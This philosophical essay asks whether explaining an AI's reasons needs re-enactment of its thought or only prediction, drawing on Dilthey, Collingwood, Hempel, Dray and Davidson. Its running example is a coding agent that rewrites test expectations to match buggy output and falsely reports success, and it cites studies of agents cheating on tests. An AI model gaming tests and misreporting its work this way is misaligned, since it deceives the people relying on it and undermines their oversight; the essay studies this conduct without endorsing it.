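# Whether attributing reasons to AI systems requires understanding from inside or only prediction from outside

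## What it is to give a reason for what a language model did

People routinely explain the behaviour of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by citing reasons. They say that a model declined a request because the request was dangerous, or that it wrote a short answer because the user seemed to be in a hurry. People ordinarily make sense of each other this way, and philosophers disagreed about how it works long before computers existed. One tradition, which includes the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey and the English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood, holds that grasping someone's reason means thinking their thought again for oneself. A rival tradition holds that observers ascribe reasons because doing so predicts behaviour. It is an open question whether either account applies to language models, and the answer affects how much anyone should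 rely on an explanation of what a model did.

Suppose a programmer has a program that calculates delivery dates, and it fails two of its tests because it mishandles leap years. Each test runs the program on a known input and compares the result with an expected date. The programmer tells a coding agent, a language model that can read files, change them and run commands, to make the failing tests pass. The agent tries two changes to the program, and neither works. It then replaces the expected dates in the test file with the wrong dates that the program produces, and reports that all tests pass. When the programmer finds out, they will naturally ask why the agent did that.

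Real agents behave similarly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) placed agents in a setting where they could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into the program. Two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated explicitly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the task's written description and told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. No honest solution could pass, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, passed 76% of the tasks in a set resembling real software projects, but only 2.9% in a comparable set of short programming problems.

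### Four answers to the programmer

One answer is that agents of this kind often edit the tests when they have access to the test file and their honest attempts have failed. This is a generalisation about outputs, based on observed links between kinds of input and kinds of output, and is not a claim about thoughts. Such knowledge can be very useful. On another set of impossible tasks, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the instruction. Every version forbade changes to the tests, but the strictest also told the model to stop and point out any faulty test. A programmer who knew this could prevent most of the cheating without any view about what goes on in the model.

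Another answer is that the agent was trying to get the tests to pass, and editing them was the easiest way left. This answer ascribes a goal to the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for this method of predicting what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally given certain beliefs and desires. A goal supports predictions that a record of past edits does not. If the programmer locks the test file, for example, an agent with this goal should look for another way to get a pass. When Zhong and colleagues locked the files, they stopped successful edits but did not eliminate other kinds of cheating, such as code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected output.

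A researcher with access to the model's internals could instead describe a mechanism. In their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that a "circuit" is the part of a network that is causally responsible for its behaviour on some task. The researcher's answer would then be that a certain circuit was active, and that the model would not have made the edit without it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did something similar, though they did not trace a full circuit. They recorded the numerical activity inside a model as it worked on impossible tasks, and found a pattern that separated passages in which it moved towards cheating from passages in which it declined to cheat. When they kept that pattern below a set level, cheating fell from about a quarter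 of the tasks to a few per cent. The result comes from one model and a small number of transcripts, but it shows that describing a mechanism can identify a part of the process that someone can alter.

Finally, someone might answer by giving a train of thought. "My instructions are to make the tests pass. My changes to the program have not worked. If the expected dates match the program's output, the tests will pass. So I should change the dates." The programmer can follow these steps and see how the edit would look sensible to someone who took the instruction literally, while still thinking it a terrible idea. This is called re-enactment, which means rethinking an agent's thought for oneself to see why it made the action reasonable to that agent.

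All four answers could be true of the same edit, but they are different kinds of answer, and each could hold where another fails. A regularity can hold without a goal, as when old pipes burst in a hard frost. A researcher could describe a circuit completely without settling whether its activity amounts to a thought. The same goal can also go with different considerations. Suppose the agent changed the dates because it thought the tests were wrong and the program was right. It would still have had the goal of making the tests pass and made the same edit, but its mistake would have been about leap years rather than about what it was allowed to do. The programmer would want to correct those two mistakes in different ways.

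### Reasons why and reasons for which

Philosophers of action have closely studied how the train of thought differs from the other answers. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) points out that there are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, supplied by its programming and surroundings. But a reason why something happened need not be a reason for which anyone acted. If I miss a lecture because I overslept, oversleeping explains my absence, but it was not my reason for staying away. If I see a doctor because I keep oversleeping, it is my reason for going. Sandis asks whether robots can also act in light of considerations that they take to favour their course of action.

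Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, calls these considerations agential reasons and shows that a small change in wording separates them from mere causes. For example, BSE, a fatal cattle disease, may be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes three kinds of reason. An operative reason, which also goes by other names, is the consideration in light of which an agent acted. A normative reason actually favours the action, and an explanatory reason explains it. Othello, for example, kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. He has no normative reason, because nothing favours the killing. His belief and his jealousy both explain it. But while he deliberates, he is thinking about Desdemona's supposed infidelity, not about his own beliefs or jealousy.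 That infidelity is his operative reason, even though it never took place.

Philosophers disagree about what an operative reason is, and the disagreement bears on where to look for a machine's reasons. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason is a pair of mental states, a belief and a favourable attitude, which together cause the action. His opponents reply that the reason is what the agent believes, not the state of believing it. If Davidson is right, a researcher could hope to find a model's reasons among the states of its network. On his opponents' view, no such state is itself a reason, though it might carry the content of one.

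The distinction also affects how we should interpret hidden influences. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and nobody mentioned its position when giving reasons. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are largely ignorant of the processes behind their choices. Sandis thinks that they conflated two questions. Position may explain why a shopper came to think that one pair was smoother, but she still acted on the consideration that it was smoother. One could similarly defend the coding agent's train of thought by saying that training explains why passing the tests carried so much weight, but passing the tests was still the agent's reason. However, this defence works for the shoppers because nobody doubts that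 they act on considerations of some kind, and whether the agent does so is the point in dispute.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths ("weights") developers can adjust. Given some text, the network computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. The software selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not follow instructions reliably. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and human rankings of the model's responses. Some people commit what Millière and Buckner call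 the redescription fallacy when they infer from this history that "it predicted the next token" is the only true answer to any question about why a model did something. This inference ignores post-training and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

A pretrained network can continue a text in the voice of almost any kind of writer. Post-training makes one voice the usual one, and the character with that voice, such as a helpful assistant, is the model's persona. When the coding agent reports "I updated the tests", the "I" refers to the persona, whose account may match the underlying computation well or poorly. Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or action. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of this text can have surprisingly little to do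 with whether the final answer is correct, even though the text reads like a record of deliberation. A chain of thought is therefore initially only a stated reason, one that the agent gives for what it did, and it may or may not be the operative reason. Researchers use the word faithfulness for the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the output.

### What "inside" and "requires" can mean

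"Inside" could refer to at least three things in a language model. The first is the agent's reasoning, meaning the considerations as they look to someone deciding what to do. The second is the internal mechanism, meaning the computation in the network, which researchers study by measuring and altering its activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). The third is felt experience, if there is any. Even with people, someone can have access to one of these without the others. A surgeon who watches a patient's brain at work may have no idea what the patient is deliberating about. A reader who follows Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number understands Euclid's reasoning from inside without needing any information about his neurons or moods.

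In the dispute over re-enactment, "inside" refers to the agent's reasoning. Even the most detailed study of a model's activations is therefore a view from outside, although in everyday speech we would call it looking inside the machine. Whether the model has felt experience is a separate question. Millière and Buckner note that a system could have some limited form of agency without being conscious, so finding that a model acts for reasons would not show that it feels anything.

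"Requires" can also mean several things. In its weakest sense, the claim is that people find hypotheses by re-enactment. The programmer imagines being in the agent's position and guesses that it either read the instruction too literally or took the tests to be wrong. The programmer can then test these guesses without further imagining, by running the agent again on the same task and adding that a colleague has checked the expected dates against a calendar. If the agent had taken the tests to be wrong, the edits should become rarer. Someone who cares only about prediction can accept all of this, because where a hypothesis comes from doesn't affect whether it is true.

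A stronger claim is that re-enactment supplies evidence, so that if an action seems reasonable once we have thought a certain thought through, the agent is more likely to have had that thought. This has some force between people, because their minds work in broadly similar ways. A language model learned from human writing but is built very differently, and it's far from obvious that it is similar enough to us for the inference to hold. Another difficulty applies even to people. Sandis (2019), in *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?*, observes that we can make an action intelligible by offering reasons for which someone could have done it, and still fail to explain why they actually did it. The trains of thought about the delivery dates and about mistaken tests both make the edit intelligible, but the model may have followed only one of them, or neither.

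The strongest claim is about what statements about reasons mean. On this view, saying that the agent changed the dates because its instructions were to make the tests pass means that it took the instructions to favour the change. Nobody could understand that statement without being able to see for themselves how the instructions might favour the change. A device that predicted every edit perfectly but lacked this understanding would not be attributing reasons at all. One can accept this claim about meaning and still reject the claim about evidence, by holding that we use re-enactment to understand what a statement about reasons means but can only find out whether it is true through experiments.

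### Four positions

The re-enactment view holds that we can understand a model's reason, if it has one, only by thinking through for ourselves the consideration it acted on. Interpretationism holds that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that ascribing them explains well, so a model has reasons if ascribing them explains its behaviour well enough. Representationalism holds that to have beliefs and desires is to have internal states that carry content and drive behaviour in the right way, so we should look for a model's reasons in its internal mechanism. The sceptical view holds that there are explanations of why models produce their outputs, but that models don't act for reasons.

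Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the sceptical view that a model's outputs are not guided by reasons, and argues that the element of chance in selecting each token does not amount to choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more guarded, finding no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them. By contrast, *Against Coercion* (2026) sets a low bar. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if it has an internal mechanism that can recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least some alternative situation, and if it would then act accordingly. The paper says that current models arguably already show some responsiveness of this sort. The fall in GPT-5's cheating under a stricter instruction looks like a good example, since the model acted differently when the instruction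 changed. But the definition also requires the mechanism to recognise the new wording as a reason, and a sceptic can accept the figures while treating them as one more regularity linking inputs to outputs.

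## Re-enactment in Dilthey and Collingwood, and Hempel's objection

Historians and philosophers developed the re-enactment view while asking how historians explain people's actions. Dilthey and Collingwood held that a historian does not explain Caesar's decisions in the way that an astronomer explains an eclipse. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, argued in 1942 that all explanations have the same structure, and that thinking oneself into another person's position proves nothing about that person. The central question in their dispute, which also arises for the coding agent, is whether showing that an action was reasonable from the agent's point of view shows why the agent did it.

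### Dilthey on explaining and understanding

Dilthey (1833–1911) spent much of his career trying to distinguish the human sciences, his term for the humanities and social sciences, from the natural sciences. At first he didn't think their methods differed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he hoped to find laws of human life like the laws of nature, and in 1887 he was still proposing three laws of the poetic imagination: poets drop the parts of an image that no longer interest them, intensify what remains, and complete it out of the concerns of their whole lives. The law of completion led him to change his mind, because it required an account of how the parts of a whole life are connected. He came to think that nobody could give one without describing the society and history in which the person lived.

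In *Ideas Concerning a Descriptive and Analytic Psychology* (1894), Dilthey set out his best-known distinction, that we explain nature but understand mental life (*Verstehen*). Patton, in *Understanding, Psychology, and the Human Sciences*, quotes Dilthey's definition of an explanatory science as one that brings a whole domain under a causal system with a small number of precisely defined elements. A physicist does this when deriving the pressure of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Some psychologists of the time hoped to do something similar by constructing thoughts and feelings out of simple sensations. Dilthey thought they had misjudged their subject. When we study nature, we observe separate events and have to guess at what connects them. But someone who hears an insult, gets angry and slams a door lives through the connection between the insult and the anger, rather than observing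 three events and then looking for a law. Dilthey called this lived experience, and he thought grasping it takes feeling and will as well as intellect.

Dilthey's distinction between explanation and understanding is less sharp than it sounds. He allowed that the human sciences might find causal laws of economic growth or scientific progress, though not a law of history as a whole. Patton also points out a tension in Dilthey's position. In the 1890s Dilthey treated the inner experience of individuals as the foundation for knowledge of culture. But building up a complex domain from simple parts is what he called explanation, so the basic method of the human sciences would have been explanation rather than understanding. Patton thinks Dilthey noticed the problem, because by 1910 he had stopped claiming that any one discipline was the foundation and had also denied that the natural and human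 sciences deal with two separate sets of facts.

Dilthey's 1894 account has a more obvious gap. People live through only their own anger, so the directness of lived experience doesn't explain how they understand anyone else.

### Expressions and the life that people share

Dilthey later held that we understand others through their expressions, meaning what they say, make and do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the last decade of his life he thought that we also get to know ourselves properly by interpreting what we have expressed, not by looking inward. He developed the idea in an essay of about 1910 on the understanding of other persons and their expressions of life.

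The essay sorts expressions by what they can reveal. A judgement or a mathematical proof means the same thing whoever states it, so a reader can understand it completely but learns very little from it about the life of the person who wrote it. An action usually reveals a purpose, but it shows only the side of a person that the circumstances brought out. A cry, a diary or a poem can reveal much more, sometimes more than its author knew. Such expressions can be sincere or insincere, but they are not true or false in the way that judgements are, and a reader can easily misinterpret them.

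Dilthey called the simplest kind of understanding elementary. We see someone swing a hammer or saw a plank, and we know what they are trying to do without having to work it out. He thought we can do this because we share a world with them, which he called "objective spirit", a term he took from Hegel. It includes language, law, manners, tools, and the arrangement of chairs in a room. A child grows up in this world and learns to read it long before being able to reason about other minds.

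Higher understanding begins when elementary understanding fails. Suppose a business partner smiles and agrees to everything, which doesn't fit how they behaved last month. We then consider other things they have said and done, form a view of their character and what they want, and use it to reinterpret the smile. We infer a connected whole from many expressions. This inference can go wrong, and Dilthey didn't claim it was certain.

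Re-experiencing, at the far end, means taking up the other person's situation and following events forward in the order that person lived them, much as an audience follows a play. Dilthey's example was Martin Luther. Dilthey admitted that he and most of his contemporaries had little capacity for religious experience of their own. Yet when he read Luther's letters and the records of the religious disputes of the period, he felt that he was living through a religious struggle more intense than any his own life could have given him. So the interpreter needs to share enough of a common life with the other person for that person's expressions to take effect, but doesn't need to have had the same experience before.

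### Caesar at the Rubicon

Collingwood's (1889–1943) account of understanding keeps the thought and leaves out most of the feeling. It rests on a distinction between the outside and the inside of an event, which he drew in *The Idea of History*, published after his death (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Robin George Collingwood*, 2006). The outside is everything about the event that we can describe in terms of bodies and their movements, such as Caesar and some other men crossing the Rubicon on a certain date. The inside is what we can describe only in terms of thought, such as Caesar's defiance of the Roman law that forbade a general to bring his troops across that river. An action is the unity of the two, and the historian studies both together.

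Collingwood thought that the word "why" has a special sense in history. A chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned pink wants to know on what kinds of occasions litmus paper turns pink, whereas a historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what Brutus thought that made him decide to do it. Collingwood held that this thought is part of what makes the stabbing the action it is, not a separate, hidden process that took place shortly before it. Some early critics missed this and accused him of crediting historians with telepathy.

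Sandis, in *Period and Place*, quotes Collingwood's example of how a historian gets from the outside to the inside. The historian is reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a fifth-century collection of Roman imperial laws. Besides translating the edict, the historian has to see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider what an emperor could have done about it and the reasons for and against each course, and so go through the process by which the emperor reached his decision. Collingwood insisted that this is "not a passive surrender to the spell of another's mind", because historians use everything they know about politics or philosophy, and judge the thought and notice its mistakes as they rethink it. If the coding agent reasoned its way to editing the tests, a programmer who rethinks that reasoning and sees exactly where it went wrong is doing what Collingwood described.

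The historian also doesn't have to share the agent's beliefs. Collingwood imagined people who avoid crossing a mountain range because they think devils live there. It would be silly for a historian to lecture them about superstition. There are no devils, but the belief in them shaped the situation in which these people had to act, and it made the long way round a sensible choice. *The justificandum of the human sciences* (2017) discusses a common view of justification that conflicts with this. On that view, if it isn't raining, nothing about the rain can justify Paul in taking his umbrella. The paper draws on Collingwood to defend a weaker sense of justification, in which a false belief can still support an action. Explaining an action then means showing that it made sense given what the agent believed.

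Collingwood's re-enactment applies only to behaviour that expresses thought, and people often act out of panic, habit or rage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the objection that he makes everyone seem to deliberate by saying that he was describing one way of studying the past, not telling historians to leave out everything else. That seems fair, but someone still has to find out which behaviour expresses thought, and Collingwood offers no test that would work on an agent whose capacity for thought is in doubt.

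### In what sense the thought is the same

Collingwood claimed that historians can rethink a past thought but cannot feel a past sensation again. A historian can learn that Caesar's feet were cold at the river, but that feeling belonged to Caesar's body on that day, and a historian who stands in the same river has a new feeling. Thoughts are different because they have a content that another person can think again.

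Collingwood's example was Plato's argument, in the *Theaetetus*, that knowledge is not merely sensation. Collingwood didn't know which philosophers Plato was attacking or what conversation had led up to the argument. Plato's thinking differed from his own as an episode in a particular life and setting, an aspect of thought that Collingwood called its immediacy. But he held that if he argued Plato's argument through for himself, he went through the same process of thought as Plato, not merely a similar one, so far as he had understood Plato correctly.

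Many readers find this baffling, because Plato was thinking in Athens in the fourth century BC and Collingwood in Oxford, so there seem to have been two processes. The most common solution is to distinguish the act of thinking from what someone thinks. If Jane and Jim both reason that all men are mortal, that Socrates is a man, and that Socrates is therefore mortal, there are two episodes of thinking but only one argument. On this reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, the historian re-enacts the content of the thought.

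Others think that Collingwood meant something stronger. Sandis reads him as rejecting the assumption that two processes must be either a single event or two copies of a type. On this reading, anyone who reasons exactly as Plato did goes through the same process. Robson (2024), in *Acts of Thought and Re-enactment in Collingwood's Philosophy of History*, goes further and defends the claim that the historian can revive the act itself. He appeals to the identity of a continuant, something that persists through time. If one person rides a bicycle on Wednesday and another rides it on Thursday, they ride the same bicycle. Robson argues that, similarly, Harold might have on Thursday the very act of thought that Carol had on Wednesday.

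The weaker reading is easier to defend and seems to be enough for the historian's purposes. It also shows that the sameness of a thought can prove little, because Collingwood goes through Plato's argument only if he has understood Plato correctly. If he has misread a sentence, he will go through a different argument, which may feel just as compelling. He could not tell which had happened from the experience of thinking it through. He would have to check the text and whatever else is known about Plato, and Hempel's objection starts from this need for evidence.

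### Hempel and Abel on empathy

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), Hempel argued that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. An explanation must give particular conditions and one or more general laws from which it follows that the event occurred. His example was a car radiator that cracks overnight. The conditions are that the radiator was full of water, its cap was screwed on tightly, and the temperature fell below freezing. The laws describe how water expands as it freezes and how much pressure the metal can withstand. Without the laws, the account would only list what happened before the crack.

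Hempel thought that historians rely on general laws, though they seldom mention them. If a historian writes that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought and sandstorms had made their lives precarious, the explanation depends on some generalisation about people moving to places where conditions are better. Hempel called such accounts explanation sketches, which further research could fill in. *Why Collingwood Matters* (D'Oro 2023) applies this view to Collingwood's mountain travellers. Their belief in devils and their desire to arrive safely become conditions, just as the water and the frost are, and the psychological law is that people who want to arrive safely avoid whatever they think is dangerous. D'Oro traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who in 1843 compared the study of human action to the study of the tides. On this view, the study of human action makes only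 rough predictions because the conditions are so complicated, but it is the same kind of science as physics.

Hempel allowed that historians often imagine themselves in the position of the people they study, but he thought this was useful only for coming up with hypotheses. A historian can feel entirely at home in someone's mind and still be mistaken about them. Explanation also doesn't require this kind of empathy, since a historian who can't feel their way into the mind of a paranoid ruler may still be able to explain the ruler's actions using the findings of abnormal psychology. The example suggests that a language model could be too strange for us to re-enact and still be open to explanation.

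The sociologist Theodore Abel made the same case in more detail in *The Operation Called Verstehen* (1948). In one of his examples, the weather suddenly turns cold, and a man sees his neighbour get up from his desk, chop some wood and light a fire. He concludes that the neighbour felt cold and wanted to get warm. According to Abel, the observer imagines how the cold would feel, imagines what lighting the fire would be meant to achieve, and then connects the two with a maxim drawn from his own life, that people who feel cold try to get warm. This shows only that the explanation is possible, because the neighbour might have been burning old letters or getting the room ready for a guest. Finding out how probable each explanation is requires further evidence from experiments, comparisons or counts of cases. Abel concluded that *Verstehen* relieves our discomfort at puzzling behaviour and gives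 us hunches, but can't verify them.

This is hard to dispute as a claim about evidence. As an objection to re-enactment, it is strongest against anyone who treats the vividness of re-experiencing as a sign of its truth, which is a temptation in Dilthey's account of reading Luther. It is weaker against Collingwood, whose historian already works from documents and ruins and has to give up an interpretation that doesn't fit them. And if Collingwood was describing what historians know when they know why someone acted, rather than recommending a way to find out, then he and Abel did not disagree about verification. But the passage about the emperor's edict reads like a set of instructions, so Hempel and Abel had some reason to take re-enactment for a method.

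### Dray's scheme and Hempel's rejoinder

William Dray, a Canadian philosopher who did much to bring Collingwood into this debate, answered Hempel in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). One of his cases was Louis XIV's decision in 1688 to withdraw military pressure on Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The decision looks like a blunder until the historian explains that Louis expected an invasion to start a long civil war in England, which would keep William busy while France did as it liked on the Continent. Dray pointed out that people accept this explanation because they can see that easing the pressure was the thing to do, given what Louis wanted and believed. They do not have in mind a law about what kings do in such circumstances. Dray called this a rational explanation.

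1. The agent was in a situation of type C, as the agent saw it and given the agent's aims.
2. In a situation of type C, the thing to do is X.
3. Therefore, the agent did X.

The general statement in this scheme is a principle of action, not a law. It states what there is reason to do, so people can fail to act on it without refuting it. If a metal fails to expand when heated, the law that metals expand when heated is false or needs amending. But if another king in Louis's position had kept up the pressure, it would not follow that easing it was the wrong thing to do, because that king might have made a mistake.

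Hempel replied in the early 1960s that the conclusion doesn't follow. Dray's premises show that X was the thing to do, but not that the agent did it, and people often fail to do the thing to do. If the premises would have been just as true had Louis kept his army where it was, they can't explain why he moved it. Hempel said that to explain the action, we have to add a premise about the agent.

1. The agent was in a situation of type C.
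2. The agent was, at the time, disposed to act rationally.
3. Agents who are disposed to act rationally will, in a situation of type C, always or nearly always do X.
4. Therefore, the agent did X, or very probably did.

Hempel thus replaces Dray's principle with a generalisation about what a certain kind of agent does and the claim that this agent was of that kind. He thought that being disposed to act rationally was like being brittle. When we say that a window broke because it was brittle and a stone hit it, we rely on a regularity in how brittle things behave. Hempel thought that explaining a king's action by his disposition to act rationally was no different in principle.

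A defender of Dray can reply that the historian already knows what Louis did and doesn't need grounds for expecting it. The historian wants to know what Louis could have seen in it. This is a reasonable point about what historians want, but an account of what would have made easing the pressure attractive is not yet an account of what moved Louis to do it. Hempel's added premise has problems of its own. There may be no single disposition to act rationally, since someone can be careful with money and hopeless in love. Often the only evidence that a person was being rational on some occasion is that what they did made sense. We normally take the premise for granted with people. With an agent of an unfamiliar kind, somebody would have to argue that it responds to reasons in situations of the relevant type before giving the rest of the explanation.

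### Having a reason and acting because of it

Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) sharpened the difficulty. He agreed with Collingwood and Dray that to explain an action is to rationalise it, that is, to show what counted in its favour from the agent's point of view. But an agent can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

Suppose that a woman gives money to a hospital in front of her employer. She cares about the hospital, and she also knows that her employer admires generosity. Either consideration would make sense of the gift, but she may have given only because she cared about the hospital, and would have done the same if she had been alone. A historian could re-enact both trains of thought and still not know which one she acted on. D'Oro illustrates the problem with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man pumping water into a house.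 He could be topping up the supply or poisoning the people inside, and the movements of his arm fit both.

Davidson's solution relied on his view that reasons are causes. The woman's concern for the hospital, together with her belief that the money would help, caused the gift, while her thoughts about her employer had no effect. This requires the belief and the desire to be actual states of the agent that made a difference, as well as premises from which the action follows. Unlike Hempel, Davidson didn't think it also required a law connecting reasons of one kind with actions of another.

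Davidson later recognised that a belief and desire can cause a movement without being the agent's reason for it. He described a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and realises that he could achieve this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands go slack and the other man falls. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have rationalised it, but he didn't let go for any reason. The states have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. One natural suggestion is that the agent must be moved by seeing how the consideration supports the action. That brings back the idea that Dray was trying to capture, so a causal account may need to include the agent's train of thought as well as a cause.

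### D'Oro's defence of humanistic understanding

Davidson's argument persuaded many philosophers that Collingwood's account was wrong as it stood. D'Oro thinks they gave up on it too quickly. Collingwood died twenty years before Davidson's paper appeared, so she openly speculates about what he would have said in reply.

She starts from his view that the word "cause" has several senses, which belong to different kinds of inquiry. In a newspaper report that a speech by the prime minister caused the House of Commons to adjourn, "caused" means that the speech gave members a motive for adjourning. When a doctor says that mosquito bites cause malaria, the cause is something that people can prevent in order to prevent the disease. In theoretical physics, a cause is a condition that guarantees its effect, whether or not anyone can do anything about it. Collingwood illustrated the difference between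 these senses with a car that stops on a steep hill. A passing physicist explains that it takes more power to move a car uphill than along level ground, while a mechanic shows the driver a loose cable. Both explanations can be right because they answer different questions, but the driver will be more interested in the cable because he can't change the hill.

An explanation that gives someone's reasons answers yet another question, namely what the point of the action was. D'Oro argues that beliefs and desires serve here as the premises of an argument that has the action as its conclusion. They are not states that came before the action, as frost comes before a cracked radiator. If we treat them as prior conditions, we end up explaining a movement of the body instead of an action.

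D'Oro then accuses Davidson of confusing the question of what kind of explanation suits actions with the question of which explanation of a particular action is correct. A driver whose car has stopped might suspect a flat battery, an empty tank or a loose cable. Only one of these explanations may be true, but all are of the same kind. "The driver pulled over to photograph the sunset" is a different kind of explanation. In the same way, D'Oro says, true and false accounts of why the man was pumping must have the same logical form, so it can't be that the false one only rationalises what he did while the true one also names a cause.

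This works well against anyone who thinks that reasons must really be psychological causes, but less well as an answer to Davidson's original question. The true explanation of the breakdown shares its form with the false ones, yet it is true because the cable was loose. What makes it true that the woman gave for the sake of the hospital and not her career? D'Oro grants that choosing between rationalisations can be difficult, but she treats this as a problem about how we know, not about what there is to know. That may satisfy someone who only wants to see the point of an action. It doesn't satisfy the programmer in the earlier example, because the right remedy depends on which train of thought the agent followed.

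D'Oro also rejects the idea that prediction requires laws. We can expect drivers to stop at a red light without having counted how many stopped last week, because we know they are supposed to stop. Her evidence that this differs from forecasting the weather is how we react when we turn out to be wrong. We blame the forecast if the sun doesn't shine as predicted, but we blame the driver if a car goes through a red light. Our expectation was about what the driver ought to do, and one bad driver doesn't show that we were mistaken about that.

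Predictions of this kind can cover cases that observed regularities alone cannot. D'Oro imagines a tourist from a distant galaxy who studies centuries of video footage of St Peter's Square and discovers that the crowd cheers whenever white smoke rises from a certain chimney. The rule is accurate, but she doesn't know that the smoke announces a new pope, so she can't tell what would happen if the cardinals changed the signal. Collingwood made a related point about feudal barons, who no doubt behaved fairly regularly while feudal society lasted. A science that recorded those regularities could not guarantee that they would hold in any other period. Someone who understands what the barons were trying to do, and which norms they accepted, can better predict what they would do when circumstances changed.

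D'Oro's traffic light example only partly supports her view. Blaming the driver shows that we had a norm in mind, but not that we could predict what would happen from the norm alone. In a city where everyone ignores red lights, a pedestrian who expected drivers to do what they ought to do would be wrong. D'Oro says that historians can form expectations from norms insofar as past agents acknowledged them, which is very close to the premise that Hempel wanted to add. So rationalising explanations do support predictions, but only about agents that we already have grounds to regard as responsive to the relevant reasons. Defenders of simulation take up the further question of whether people could make such predictions from a theory alone, without reasoning things through for themselves.

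### What the two accounts would ask of a language model

Neither Dilthey nor Collingwood discussed thinking machines, so the demands below are an application of their views that neither of them made.

On Dilthey's account, a reader can completely understand a correct proof written by a language model, because the proof means the same whoever or whatever produced it. Elementary understanding also works on most of what a model writes. Its developers trained it on a large written record of what Dilthey called objective spirit, and when the coding agent reports that it has updated the tests, a programmer easily understands the sentence. But higher understanding goes from expressions to the life that they express, so it would require much more. The model's words and actions would have to come out of a continuing life in which thinking, feeling and willing belong together, and that life would have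 to be somebody's. Patton notes that Dilthey rejected the idea of a collective mind of a people, which was popular with some of his contemporaries, because he held that only individuals are real subjects. He would presumably also have rejected the suggestion that a model's text expresses the mind of everyone whose writing went into its training.

Someone who reads a model's account of loneliness may follow it from within and be moved by it, but audiences respond the same way to characters in plays, so re-experiencing can succeed even when nobody had the original experience. On Dilthey's terms, then, a reader might be able to re-experience the model's persona and still have no grounds for thinking that the model has lived through anything.

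Collingwood would demand less feeling. He thought that sensations could not be re-enacted even in Caesar's case, so their absence would not in itself rule out re-enacting a model's thought. He would require the model's behaviour to have an inside, meaning that the model acted because of something it thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of the actions that history studies as those of "reasonable agents in pursuit of ends determined by their reason". A coding agent pursues an end that a programmer typed in, with habits that its developers trained into it. That may not disqualify it, since a soldier carrying out an order can still reason about how to do it. But the agent would at least have to treat its instructions as something it could follow or disregard, as Caesar treated the law about the river, and not simply produce outputs that happen to fit them.

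The disagreement about sameness also matters here. If re-enactment concerns only the content of a thought, it makes no difference that a model runs on computer chips. The programmer can think the same thing as the agent, as long as the consideration that matching dates would make the tests pass played a part in what the agent did. If Robson is right that the historian revives the act of thought itself, there must have been an act to revive, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether anything in the computation qualifies as one.

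The programmer is better off than Collingwood's historian in one respect. Most of the emperor's situation is lost, but the programmer can often recover every instruction, file and error message that the agent received. The agent may also have left a chain of thought, which the programmer can argue through as Collingwood argued through Plato, although it is only a stated reason. Collingwood also held, in a passage Sandis quotes, that readers must bring to a text "an experience sufficiently like" the author's own. Programmers who put themselves in the agent's place will be inclined to bring their own tiredness, fear of missing a deadline and memory of the last time a test file was wrong. They would have to leave out whatever the agent lacked, just as a historian has to set aside the knowledge that there are no devils in the mountains. The historian still knows roughly what remains of the travellers'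 point of view, because they were human beings who wanted to get home alive, but it's much less clear what would remain in the case of a language model.

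## Why theory may be unable to replace one's own reasoning

Hempel let historians imagine themselves in someone else's position as long as they treated the result as a hunch. He assumed that good enough generalisations about people could do the same job without the imagining. In the 1980s several philosophers began to doubt that anyone had such generalisations. Their opponents defended the "theory theory", the view that people explain and predict each other by applying a theory of how beliefs, desires and other mental states interact. Hardly anyone could state this theory, so defenders of the view usually say that we know it tacitly, much as we know the grammar of our first language. On the rival view, we simulate other people by reasoning from pretended beliefs and desires, using our own minds as models of theirs.

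### Heal on relevance

In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, the philosopher Jane Heal (1994) focuses on how we work out what another person will conclude or do when we know some of what she thinks. Heal grants that anyone who can do this knows some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But these truths are too general for us to predict from them what a particular person will conclude from particular beliefs.

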